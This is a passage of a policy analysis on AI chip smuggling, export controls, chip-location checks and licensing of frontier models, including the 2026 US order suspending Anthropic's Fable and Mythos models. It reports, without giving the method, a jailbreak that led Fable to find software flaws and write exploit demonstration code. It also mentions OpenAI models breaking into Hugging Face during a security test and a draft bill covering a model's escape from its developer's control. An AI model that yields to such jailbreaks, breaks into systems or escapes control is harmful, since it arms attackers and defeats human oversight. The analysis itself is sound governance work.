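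Other estimates overlap with Epoch's. CNAS (2025) found 132 Chinese online listings for restricted chips, implying a stock of about 100,000 H100s, though it calls the data patchy and probably unreliable. It estimates that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. Trade records provide a check that does not depend on journalists or informers. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. At Supermicro's prices, the difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents.

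Chinese companies can also rent chips located outside China, which was generally legal until late 2026. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, an article from May 2026, estimates that they likely rent about 670,000 H100-equivalents. It also calculates an upper limit of about 9 million by taking the 20 million sold worldwide and subtracting sales to China, chips whose owners don't rent them out, and chips set aside for American frontier developers.

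ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, counting chips from every source, including rented ones. A second ChinaTalk analyst estimated 2.8 million from the computing that Chinese AI services probably need, but admits that much of this was guesswork. If these figures are roughly right, smuggled and rented chips make up about half of China's computing power. ChinaTalk also argues that the American government can't know how much computing Chinese companies rent unless cloud providers have to identify their customers.

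Some chips go to China legally. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay under the American limits, and China imported almost $18 billion worth between 2024 and April 2025, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s. Legal sales could matter far more than smuggling. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated that the United States would gain 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if it banned all AI chip exports to China and nobody smuggled any. Allowing sales of a newer Nvidia chip, the B30A, would greatly shrink that lead.

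China's own chips are the only source that American officials can't license or seize, though they can restrict what goes into them. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia will ship about 23 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's output is therefore under 4% of Nvidia's, and at most 6% on Epoch's most generous assumptions. Ascend chips are slower than Nvidia's, and Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside the processor.

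SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, is more optimistic about Chinese production and thinks SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend processor dies a year if it gave all its advanced capacity to them. Both can be right, because a die without memory is not a working AI chip. Epoch estimates that about 430,000 of the chips Huawei plans for 2026 depend on a stockpile of Samsung memory left over from 2024 and on memory smuggled in 2025, and assumes that Huawei will use up the stockpile this year. With Chinese-made memory alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Memory is also smaller than a server and easier to smuggle, so it is an important target for customs officers.

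Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggled computing power tripled from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. Epoch also reports that the amount of computing power sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so smuggling would have mattered less each year if it had stayed constant.

### What Washington did between January 2025 and December 2026

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the broadest attempt to close the routes through third countries. According to the law firm Miller & Chevalier, the rule sorted countries into three tiers. Those in the first could buy advanced chips without a licence, those in the second could expect approval of licence applications, and those in the third, which included China, could expect refusal. The rule was also meant to limit Chinese use of data centers abroad, and it covered some model weights. Companies had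 until 15 May 2025 to comply, but that month the new administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

Policy on direct sales changed repeatedly. In April 2025 the Commerce Department required a licence for the H20. The Financial Times reported that smugglers then moved over $1 billion of AI chips into China in about three months. Washington lifted the restriction in July, but Beijing then restricted H20 imports.

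In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the stronger H200 in return for a 25% fee. According to Pillsbury, a January 2026 rule then replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips up to roughly the H200's level. The H200 was a generation old, but IFP found that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still mainly used chips of that generation in December 2025. Unrestricted sales would therefore have seriously weakened the controls.

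Few H200s seem to have gone to China. Official testimony in July 2026 described exports as "minimal". Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by the end of November, Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s to China and had told investors to expect no revenue there. It still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October.

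Chinese companies could rent advanced chips without a licence for longer than they could buy them. In May 2026 the Commerce Department confirmed that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies still need licences to acquire advanced chips (CM Trade Law, 2026), but its guidance did not cover renting them. A rule from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, took effect on 19 November. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data center in the world that the supplier knows will provide "significant" computing power to a company headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. It also requires licences for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

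"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) converts this into about 750 H100s. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the limit applies to one data center or to several linked ones, and operators already above it have 90 days to get a licence. A Chinese company might try to rent smaller amounts from several unconnected operators. That would be enough for experiments and for serving customers, but awkward for one large training run, whose chips have to exchange data constantly.

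The rule covers chip rental indirectly, by penalising the supplier or data center that puts the chips to a forbidden use. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department require licenses for remote access itself if that access posed a serious risk, according to Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. The House of Representatives passed the act 369 to 22 in January 2026, according to Spheron, a company that rents out chips.

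Three other bills were closer to becoming law in early December. Eastland reports that congressional leaders had agreed to attach them to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, to China for at least 18 months, and has its own provisions on rented chips. The Match Act would press allied countries to restrict their sales of chipmaking machines. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to include a way to detect diversion.

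### Checking where a chip is and what it is doing

The simplest way to locate a chip is to send someone to look, and a count revealed Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips. But counts are slow, and a smuggler who expects an inspection can borrow servers for the day. Alternatively, trusted servers can send the chip a coded challenge that only that chip can answer, and time the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a reply after two thousandths of a second proves that the chip is within 300 kilometres of the server. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip look farther away, but can't make it look nearer. The check therefore confirms that a chip is roughly where it should be, provided nobody has extracted its secret key.

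American chipmakers have disagreed about whether this is practical. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could meet the requirements. His account is weak evidence on its own, because he wants the bill passed and they put nothing in writing. But Nvidia has since acted on much the same assumption. Eastland writes that Nvidia will require "neocloud" customers outside the United States, smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can show where processors are for government audits.

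Locating the chips of cooperative customers is therefore close to routine. It is less clear how well any of these tools would work against an owner who controls the building and wants to falsify their results. A chip that stops responding is at least a warning, and if this keeps happening with one supplier's chips, officials can refuse that supplier more.

The March 2026 text of the Chip Security Act does not require the strongest method and lets Commerce choose among several, including "periodic" audits. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger who says she has no legal background, objects that inspections must be random or at very short notice to catch anyone. She also thinks the deadline, a year after enactment, is too late. Both criticisms seem right, and Commerce could address both without new legislation. The requirement would apply only to chips exported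 or transferred once it is in force, so it would not cover chips already in China.

Verifying what a chip is used for is much harder than verifying where it is. Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance with a research ban, including inspecting training runs for forbidden methods and restricting chips to approved models. He warns that some are not ready for use. Unlike location software, such checks would need access to a company's code or data, and rival governments would have to trust the equipment used.

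### What the leaked chips could train, and what one attacker needs

Suppose a single developer had all 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents and used them for one training run. At their full rated speed, they would perform

660,000 × 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second × 7.78 million seconds ≈ 10^28 operations

in 90 days. Real training runs achieve only part of the rated speed, because chips wait for data and for one another. At 30%, which is a reasonable assumption for a large cluster, the total is 3 × 10^27.

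For comparison, training xAI's Grok 4, a frontier model from July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations by outside estimates. If the largest training runs have kept growing fivefold a year, one at the end of 2026 would take around 5 × 10^27.

| Smuggled chips (H100-equivalents) | Operations in 90 days | Compared with Grok 4 | Compared with a late-2026 run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 290,000 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 2.7 times | 0.3 times |
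| 660,000 | 3.0 × 10^27 | 6 times | 0.6 times |
| 1.6 million | 7.4 × 10^27 | 15 times | 1.5 times |

So together the smuggled chips could have trained any model of 2025, and on the middle estimate they fall somewhat short of the largest runs of late 2026. But they are spread among many buyers, and one seller told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time. A buyer with 300 H100s could do about 1.4 × 10^24 operations in 90 days, less than a three-hundredth of the compute used to train Grok 4. Even if one company had received the whole Supermicro shipment, it could have done only slightly more than one training run of Grok 4's size.

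Final training runs also use only a small part of a leading developer's computing. Qian, a scholar at the Centre for the Governance of AI, reports that SemiAnalysis projected pre-training would take 7% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing by late 2026, down from 67% in early 2024. Developers also use chips for post-training, experiments and serving customers. A Chinese company with barely enough computing for one large run will still fall behind a rival that has enough for the experiments as well.

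An attacker who downloads a published model needs none of this. GLM-5.2's 750 gigabytes of weights fit on six of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips, which have 144 gigabytes of memory each, and eight leave room for the working memory the model needs as it runs. At the price of about $20,000 a chip that Epoch assumes, eight would cost about $160,000. Four would be enough for the compressed version. Eight of these chips have about the rated speed of four H100s. That is about one part in 165,000 of the smuggled stock and half the size of the clusters that Scher considers effectively undetectable. If the attacker rents eight H100s instead, he uses about 1% of the November rule's threshold, and that rule covers only customers with headquarters in embargoed countries.

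### Whom the controls slow down

Qian argues that chips and memory, not electricity or talent, limit Chinese developers, since cheap power can't make up for missing processors. Minor states are even more vulnerable to chip controls because they have no domestic supplier like Huawei. A state such as North Korea could collect a few hundred chips through brokers, but it is unlikely to get the tens of thousands that a modern frontier training run needs.

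Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* accepts that export controls delay rivals and impose costs, but argues that they no longer determine who leads in AI. Chinese models built under these restrictions made up 41% of Hugging Face downloads over the past year. This is a good argument against expecting chip controls to secure permanent American leadership, but the delay could still help someone preparing defenses, depending on how long it lasts.

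The figures above suggest that China would have about half as much computing power if the controls stopped all smuggling and renting. If the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 a year, a developer with half the chips would have to wait ln 2 / ln 3 years, or almost eight months, before it could train the same model. At a factor of 10, the wait would be under four months. If the developer's remaining supply of chips also grew 2.5-fold a year, the waits would shrink to about four months and two and a half months. These rough figures assume perfect enforcement, and they fit Kapoor and Narayanan's estimate of a few months at most. If enforcement stopped only half of the smuggling and renting, the delay would be less than half as long.

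The control directly delays states and companies, and the delay recurs with each new generation of models for as long as the chip shortage lasts. It affects a terrorist group or a lone hacker only by delaying the publication of models they could use. If a developer outside China with plenty of chips publishes an equally capable model first, the control gives defenders no extra time against such attackers.

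## What licensing could and did do in 2026

Chip controls can't stop a developer that already has enough chips from publishing a dangerous model. A government that wants to prevent that needs a rule about the model itself. A licence is the strictest such rule short of a ban. A power to halt a model already in use is weaker, because the developer doesn't have to ask first, and the weights may be on thousands of private machines by the time officials object.

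### Where a licence can attach

A government could demand permission at six points in a model's life.

| Point | What a licence there can catch | What it misses once comparable weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Training | A large run, before the model exists | People who adapt a published model, which takes little computing |
| Internal use | A developer's own staff and agents using an unreleased model | Everyone outside the company |
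| Release | Publication of the weights, or the opening of a service to the public | Every copy already made |
| Export | Weights sent abroad and, on a disputed reading, foreigners' use of a hosted model | Foreigners who download an equivalent, and all domestic users |
| Hosting | Cloud companies that run models for others, including downloaded models | Attackers with their own machines or a host abroad |
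| Customer access | Individual users of a closed model | Anyone who switches to the published one |

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work on open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints, the steps an activity has to pass through. For a model that isn't yet public, the most important chokepoint is release, because it is the last moment when one decision covers every future user. After release, the main one left is hosting. An attacker who can't afford the eight or so data-center chips that a model like GLM-5.2 needs has to rent them, and the host's licence could require it to check its customers. Those checks would not affect someone who runs a much smaller model on a gaming card.

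A training licence would apply earliest, but officials would have to decide before anyone could test the model. They would have to rely on the size of the training run, which predicts a model's abilities less well each year. An internal-use licence would mostly guard against accidents. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July were taking a security test, so a licence for release or customer access would not have covered them.

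### The exemption for published weights

For a few months the United States had a licence designed for model weights. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created an export category, 4E091, for the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, excluding open-weight models. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, exporters needed a licence to send weights in this category to any country.

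*The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that the new category did not apply to published weights. Under older export law, technology counts as "published" when its owner makes it available to the public without restricting further distribution. Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen models were therefore automatically exempt, and the post calls the rule largely symbolic as a result. A company could have needed a licence to send its weights to one customer in Brazil, but not after posting them publicly.

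The usual defense of the exemption, which Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* repeats, is that nobody can contain weights after publication. That is a good reason not to require licences for copies already in circulation, but it doesn't explain why a developer should be free to publish a new model, when a licence could still have an effect. Lawmakers could require permission for first publication and leave older models alone.

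Washington never enforced the Diffusion Rule, so the exemption had little practical effect under it. But the export regulations still contain the general exemption for published technology, and anyone drafting a new export licence for weights would have to deal with it.

### The speech objection

The general exemption also protects free speech, which raises a constitutional problem for any American licence to publish weights. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but wants any licensing regime to include First Amendment protections either way.

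American courts are most suspicious of "prior restraints", rules that make people get permission before they speak. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held, in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, that the source code of an encryption program was speech and that requiring an export licence for it was an unlawful prior restraint. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. Model weights are arguably closer to a machine part than source code is, because programmers read source code to learn one another's ideas and hardly anybody reads a file of 750 billion numbers that way. But researchers publish weights to share their results, and a judge could well treat that as speech.

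If judges did, licensing would become harder but not necessarily impossible. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly, go to court promptly and carry the burden of proof. An AI authority bound by similar rules might have a few weeks to show that a model crossed a stated line, and if it failed, the developer could publish.

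Testers can probably assess a model within a week, at least for hacking. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, promised to release the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes published their assessment a week after the launch, four days before that deadline. Neither institute had the power to delay the release of the weights.

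### The directive of 12 June

In June 2026 the US government imposed a licence on two closed Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Anthropic had released both on 9 June. Fable, with strong safeguards, went to the public, while Mythos, with fewer safeguards, went to a small group of vetted partners. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable beforehand and approved its release.

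Three days later, at 1 p.m. Washington time, officials told Anthropic to withdraw the models. They cited a national security threat but gave no details, according to a source quoted in Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models*. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick followed at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

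Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) describes the letter. Lutnick feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Anthropic would now need a licence to export them anywhere, or to transfer them to a foreign national inside the United States. This requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance.

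Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, Americans included.

Commerce eased the order after two weeks. A letter of 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), waived the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for the organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", and Fable stayed restricted. Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reports that more than 100 American institutions were approved. On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models. Fable returned to users worldwide the next day, but by mid-July Mythos was still available only to approved American institutions.

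### Whether the jailbreak justified it

The government acted because Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the technique led Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable, found the same vulnerabilities when Anthropic gave them the same tasks. Every model Anthropic tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration code.

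If that is right, the order kept nothing from a foreign intelligence service that it could not get by downloading Kimi. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and it tested only the tasks in Amazon's report, so a more persistent attacker might have got more out of Fable. According to Axios, the administration says that Amazon raised concerns and Anthropic failed to respond seriously. But Anthropic named the models and the tasks, so the government could check Anthropic's claim, and Commerce lifted the controls less than three weeks after imposing them.

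In return, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, and says it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. By Anthropic's own argument this was a poor trade, because it took some help away from honest programmers without denying attackers anything they couldn't find elsewhere.

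Anthropic and several partners have since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria: how far they take a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they unlock, how easily someone can turn them into an attack, and how easily others can find them. Amazon's discovery would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's comparison holds. If an authority had published such a scale before June, others could have checked the grounds for its decision.

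### A doubtful legal basis

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets its Bureau of Industry and Security privately tell one company that it now needs a licence. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) notes that the bureau sent Nvidia such letters in 2025 about products for China. No notice appeared in the Federal Register, where agencies publish their rules. An export-control expert cited by Reuters said Commerce had never before used its power under a 2018 law to control emerging technologies.

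Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the letter's legal basis novel and uncertain. It cited a provision on military-intelligence users from a short list of countries, yet it covered every foreign national. Under the regulations, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country, but only if the technology is "released." A user who types a question into Fable never sees its weights or code, and the bureau said in 2016 that potential access is not a release.

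Commerce could reply that users can copy a model through distillation. The essay compares distillation to reverse-engineering software. The rule on foreigners inside the United States does not cover ready-to-run software, even though a skilled engineer can work out the source code from it. The comparison may understate how practical distillation has become, but the text of the rules still seems to favour Anthropic.

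Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor writing on Lawfare, suggests instead that a model's answers about cyberattacks could count as "technology", which the rules define as information necessary to develop or use controlled items. He thinks this argument would justify a ban on all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters didn't work. The *Harvard Law Review* essay objects that Lutnick's letter named the models and did not mention particular answers. On 23 June the company Legion Legaltech sued the government, arguing that access to a model is not a release. Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

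### What the shutdown proves about control

Less than five hours passed between the first call and the letter, and by the end of the day Anthropic had begun withdrawing a model that it says hundreds of millions of people could use. A government can switch off a hosted model almost at once if the developer is within its jurisdiction and obeys, as Anthropic did although it considered the order unjustified. The US government could not have done the same to Z.ai, which released GLM-5.2 with open weights the next day. The release gave users an alternative, but its timing doesn't support Lawfare's description of it as the market's reply to the order, because Z.ai can't have trained and prepared a model overnight.

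Switching a model off for selected people is much harder than switching it off for everyone. The order applied to foreigners, but the shutdown also cut off American hospitals and banks, because Anthropic had never needed to know its users' citizenship. The list of 26 June worked better because it named organisations, which know who their employees are. A government that wants to license individual users would have to make providers collect identity documents before an emergency.

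The bluntness also had a downside abroad. French President Emmanuel Macron warned at the G7 summit in June that an America able to "turn off the switch" overnight would damage both the economies that build on its AI and its own AI companies. Foreign companies that take the warning seriously have a reason to move to downloadable models, which a licence on hosted access cannot control.

Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The June order came in an unpublished letter, and Anthropic says it received only verbal evidence of the threat, so the company could hardly have known in advance what would trigger such an order or how to avoid one.

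### Vetting by companies, and a request to OpenAI

Companies had begun vetting users before the government stepped in. TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* reports that by June about 150 organisations had received Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing and had found more than 10,000 critical flaws in their own systems. Finding these flaws doesn't fix them, but this suggests that defenders can make use of even a few months of exclusive access. OpenAI's Daybreak scheme works similarly.

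These schemes restrict customer access without any law, and they can be precise because the company knows whom it admitted. But each company decides for itself which customers are safe, and their decisions differ. Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parent companies are on a Pentagon list of companies with likely ties to China's military. Google says it allows such use under terms that ban distillation, while OpenAI allows some Chinese-owned customers where it can enforce its protections. A government could close this gap by basing licence decisions on who owns the customer, as the November chip rule does with where a customer is headquartered.

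The White House meanwhile tried something between company vetting and a licence when it asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of government-approved partners. OpenAI complied. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that OpenAI released the model to a short list on 26 June, the same day Anthropic could again offer Mythos to its approved users. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it doesn't "believe this kind of government access process should become the long-term default".

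The review was formally a request. HSF Kramer asks how voluntary such a review can be, and the doubt is reasonable, since the government had shut down Anthropic's best models with a letter two weeks earlier. Anthropic's concessions also look much like licence conditions. It promised designated officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, a chance to test the models' safeguards before broad release, and prompt notice of serious jailbreaks.

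An executive order of 2 June asked federal agencies to set up, by August, a formal process for assessing models' hacking abilities. Such a process could make decisions more predictable, but companies can decline a voluntary review, and the process gives officials no power over foreign developers.

### Powers and proposals in December 2026

Few of the available measures are strictly licences. Most let an authority stop a model after its developer has decided to release it.

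| Measure | Does the developer need prior permission? | Does it reach open weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce's "is informed" letter | Yes, for the company and model named | Not after publication |
| EU AI Act | No, but the European Commission can restrict or recall a model | Yes, for models with systemic risk, though copies stay in circulation |
| White House accord | No, it is voluntary | Only if a signatory chooses to apply it |
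| FRONTIER Act (House bill) | No, it is a power to halt deployment | Only if publishing weights counts as deployment |
| Anthropic's draft bill | No, a judge can order a suspension | In principle, if the judge acts before publication |

The European Union has the broadest power already in law. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and to fine a provider that doesn't comply up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Act exempts many open-weight models from some paperwork, but not those that pose a systemic risk. A provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will meet the compute threshold, so officials may hear of a large open model before anyone can download it. They can then try to persuade the provider to wait. If the provider publishes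 anyway, a recall would keep law-abiding European companies from using the model but do little to stop criminals.

President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord on 29 September, but no Chinese developer did. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce those promises in court. Meta publishes some of its models, so an auditor there could at least warn against a release.

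Two proposals in Congress have some bipartisan support. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, the FRONTIER Act, introduced by Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune has drafted a bill on catastrophic AI risks with Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz, but the article mentions no licence in it.

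Anthropic has circulated its own, much more detailed draft. A court could block a model's release or use only if the model posed an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Evaluators on a Commerce Department registry would examine developers, who could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent threat would have 72 hours to tell Commerce. Only Commerce could then ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model.

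Under this bill the June order would almost certainly have failed, since a jailbreak that turns up minor flaws falls far short of $1 billion in imminent damage. Anthropic drafted the thresholds that would bind it, so they deserve close scrutiny. The word "imminent" may matter more than the dollar amounts. If a new model could guide a novice through making a virus, an attack might come a year after release, or never, and a judge might not call that imminent. Yet for an open-weight model, a court order could help only in the days before publication. A threshold based on what a model enables, rather than on how soon someone will use it, would suit open weights better.

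The bill gives developers more protection than the June letter did, because the government would have to persuade a judge to approve its order. This also partly answers the speech objection. But a procedure that begins with an evaluator's finding works on open weights only if the evaluator sees the model before the public does, and none of these measures guarantees that for every developer. A short waiting period between notifying an authority and publishing weights would guarantee this, at least for developers within the authority's reach. It would burden developers less than a licence, because they could publish when the period ended unless the authority objected.

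Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* opposes banning open models but argues that their developers are still responsible for reducing foreseeable risks. Developers can't patch copies on other people's machines, but they can test a model before publication, leave dangerous material out of its training data, or hold it back, as Z.ai did for two weeks with GLM-5.3.

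The main gap in every American proposal is jurisdiction. A judge in Washington could perhaps order an American website to stop distributing a Chinese model, but couldn't order the developer to stop publishing it, as Beijing could. Uren reported in July that the Chinese government was apparently weighing export restrictions on AI technology, including open-weight models. A Chinese export licence would apply to developers outside American jurisdiction before they publish, which is the only point where a licence could work.

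## Telling technical, political and self-inflicted infeasibility apart

In October 2026, Beijing proposed an export licence for AI models, with automatic approval for companies that publish theirs openly. Chinese officials could make that licence stricter, but nobody can recall GLM-5.2 from the machines that already hold a copy. People call both stricter licensing and recall infeasible, although only the obstacle to stricter licensing could be removed.

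### Two questions, and a separate claim about cost

Two questions sort such claims, once the speaker has said which actor the control should stop, from what, and for how long.

1. If every relevant government cooperated, would the control still fail? If so, the infeasibility is technical.
2. If not, could the party that calls it infeasible remove the obstacle by its own decision? If so, the infeasibility is self-inflicted. Otherwise it is political.

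"Cooperated" needs a limit, because governments willing to do anything could confiscate every computer. A sensible limit is laws about as strict as those they already enforce on explosives. When a control is meant to restrain a state, that state doesn't count as a relevant government, because a state that cooperated wouldn't need restraining.

Whether an obstacle is political or self-inflicted depends on who is describing it. If an American senator says that Chinese companies will keep publishing weights, the obstacle is political, but a Chinese minister who says so is describing his own government's policy. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* notes that the decision to release weights rests solely with developers, so a developer who says that dangerous weights will get out anyway may be predicting his own behaviour. But if four rivals are about to publish something equivalent,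 his restraint would achieve little, and the obstacle is political even for him.

People often mix these three claims with a fourth, that the control would work but do more harm than good. The R Street Institute argues that nobody could feasibly shut down open-source development, and adds that there is "no reason to want to". The first claim needs evidence about enforcement, while the second needs evidence about the value of open software. One can separate them by asking whether the speaker would still oppose the control if it stopped every attacker, as R Street's second claim suggests it would.

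Its evidence for the first half is that two security firms, Vidoc and Aisle, got results comparable to those of Claude Mythos from older open models working in parallel. That is a good reason to doubt that restricting Mythos kept the ability to find flaws scarce. But the firms used models that were already public, so their results don't show that a company couldn't withhold its next model.

Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues against spending political capital on a ban now, but does not claim that control is impossible. The blog's author doubts that open weights are sustainable in the long term, but would rather wait for that to become clear. He expects closed models to stay about six months ahead, which would give some warning. New evidence could change this judgement, but published weights would still be impossible to recall.

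### Ten common claims

| Claim | Would the control fail even if governments cooperated? | Could the speaker remove the obstacle? | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can recall published weights | Yes, private machines hold copies | No | Technical |
| Nobody can keep future weights unpublished | No, while few companies can train such models | Developers and their governments can, for their own models | Self-inflicted for them, political for others |
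| China will not restrain its developers | No | Beijing can, Washington can't | Political when an American says it |
| A pause is impossible | Probably not for large training runs, perhaps for small secret experiments | Washington and Beijing can each stop only their own companies | Mostly political |
| Smugglers will get chips into China | Partly: some chips would get through, but far fewer | Washington can pay for more inspections, but can't enforce the law in Malaysia | Technical for a remnant, otherwise political and self-inflicted |
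| Cheap training ends all control | Yes for a fixed capability, at some date; not yet for the frontier | No | Technical, but only from that date |
| Nobody can protect weights from the best state hackers | Probably, with today's security | Only in part | Technical for now |
| Rivals will copy closed models through distillation | Partly | Providers can tighten checks and share warnings | Partly self-inflicted |
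| Export law exempts published weights | No | Washington can change the rule, if the courts allow it | Self-inflicted |
| Control would weaken defenders and entrench big companies | No | Does not arise | Cost |

These classifications are judgements, and several could change within a year. The first claim, which the Centre for Future Generations also makes, is the safest. It shows only that a control on publication has to work before anything is published, though writers often treat it as proof of the second claim.

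Training a model to any fixed level of capability eventually becomes cheap. An argument that relies on this needs a date, which depends on how fast costs fall. Until someone outside the controls can afford to train the model and wants to publish it, the obstacle to central control is political.

### Why Beijing has let its companies publish

Attackers anywhere can use model weights that a Chinese company uploads, so much of the case against central control depends on what the Chinese government will allow. Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, is certain in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the government can stop companies from releasing weights, by law or other means. He infers that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk.

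Open models put Chinese technology into workflows around the world and undercut American companies' prices. They help start-ups attract investors and staff. They also suit companies that are short of chips and would struggle to serve so many users themselves.

Webster weighs these benefits against several dangers that might change officials' minds. He doubts that fear of dissidents will change them, because the government already checks identities and monitors the platforms where anyone could reach a large audience, and the most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity.

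He thinks a cyber threat to China could do it, but perhaps later than outsiders expect. China already considers itself very vulnerable to American hacking, and an open model changes how it is vulnerable more than whether it is. A new model also makes a difference only to an attacker who wants to attack China, has the skill and computing power to do so, and lacks only a better model.

A demonstration that a model can help make a new pathogen might alarm Chinese leaders more. Even then, they could require companies to filter training data or strengthen refusals instead of banning releases. Chinese developers trail American ones by about six months, so officials may expect the Americans to encounter any new danger first, which would give Beijing time to block a release. Webster thinks a major incident could well lead Beijing to stop the most advanced releases.

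The weakness of the plan to follow and swerve is that it depends on the danger appearing promptly in the American model. A terrorist group might take a year to turn a model's advice into a weapon, and Chinese companies could publish several equivalent models before officials saw the incident they were waiting for.

Webster also warns against reading too much into Xi Jinping's call in July to "encourage open source and openness". In the same speech, Xi asked for stronger awareness of risk and for AI to remain controllable. Webster sees an unresolved tension between openness and control, and events since then have mostly supported his view.

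### China's draft licence

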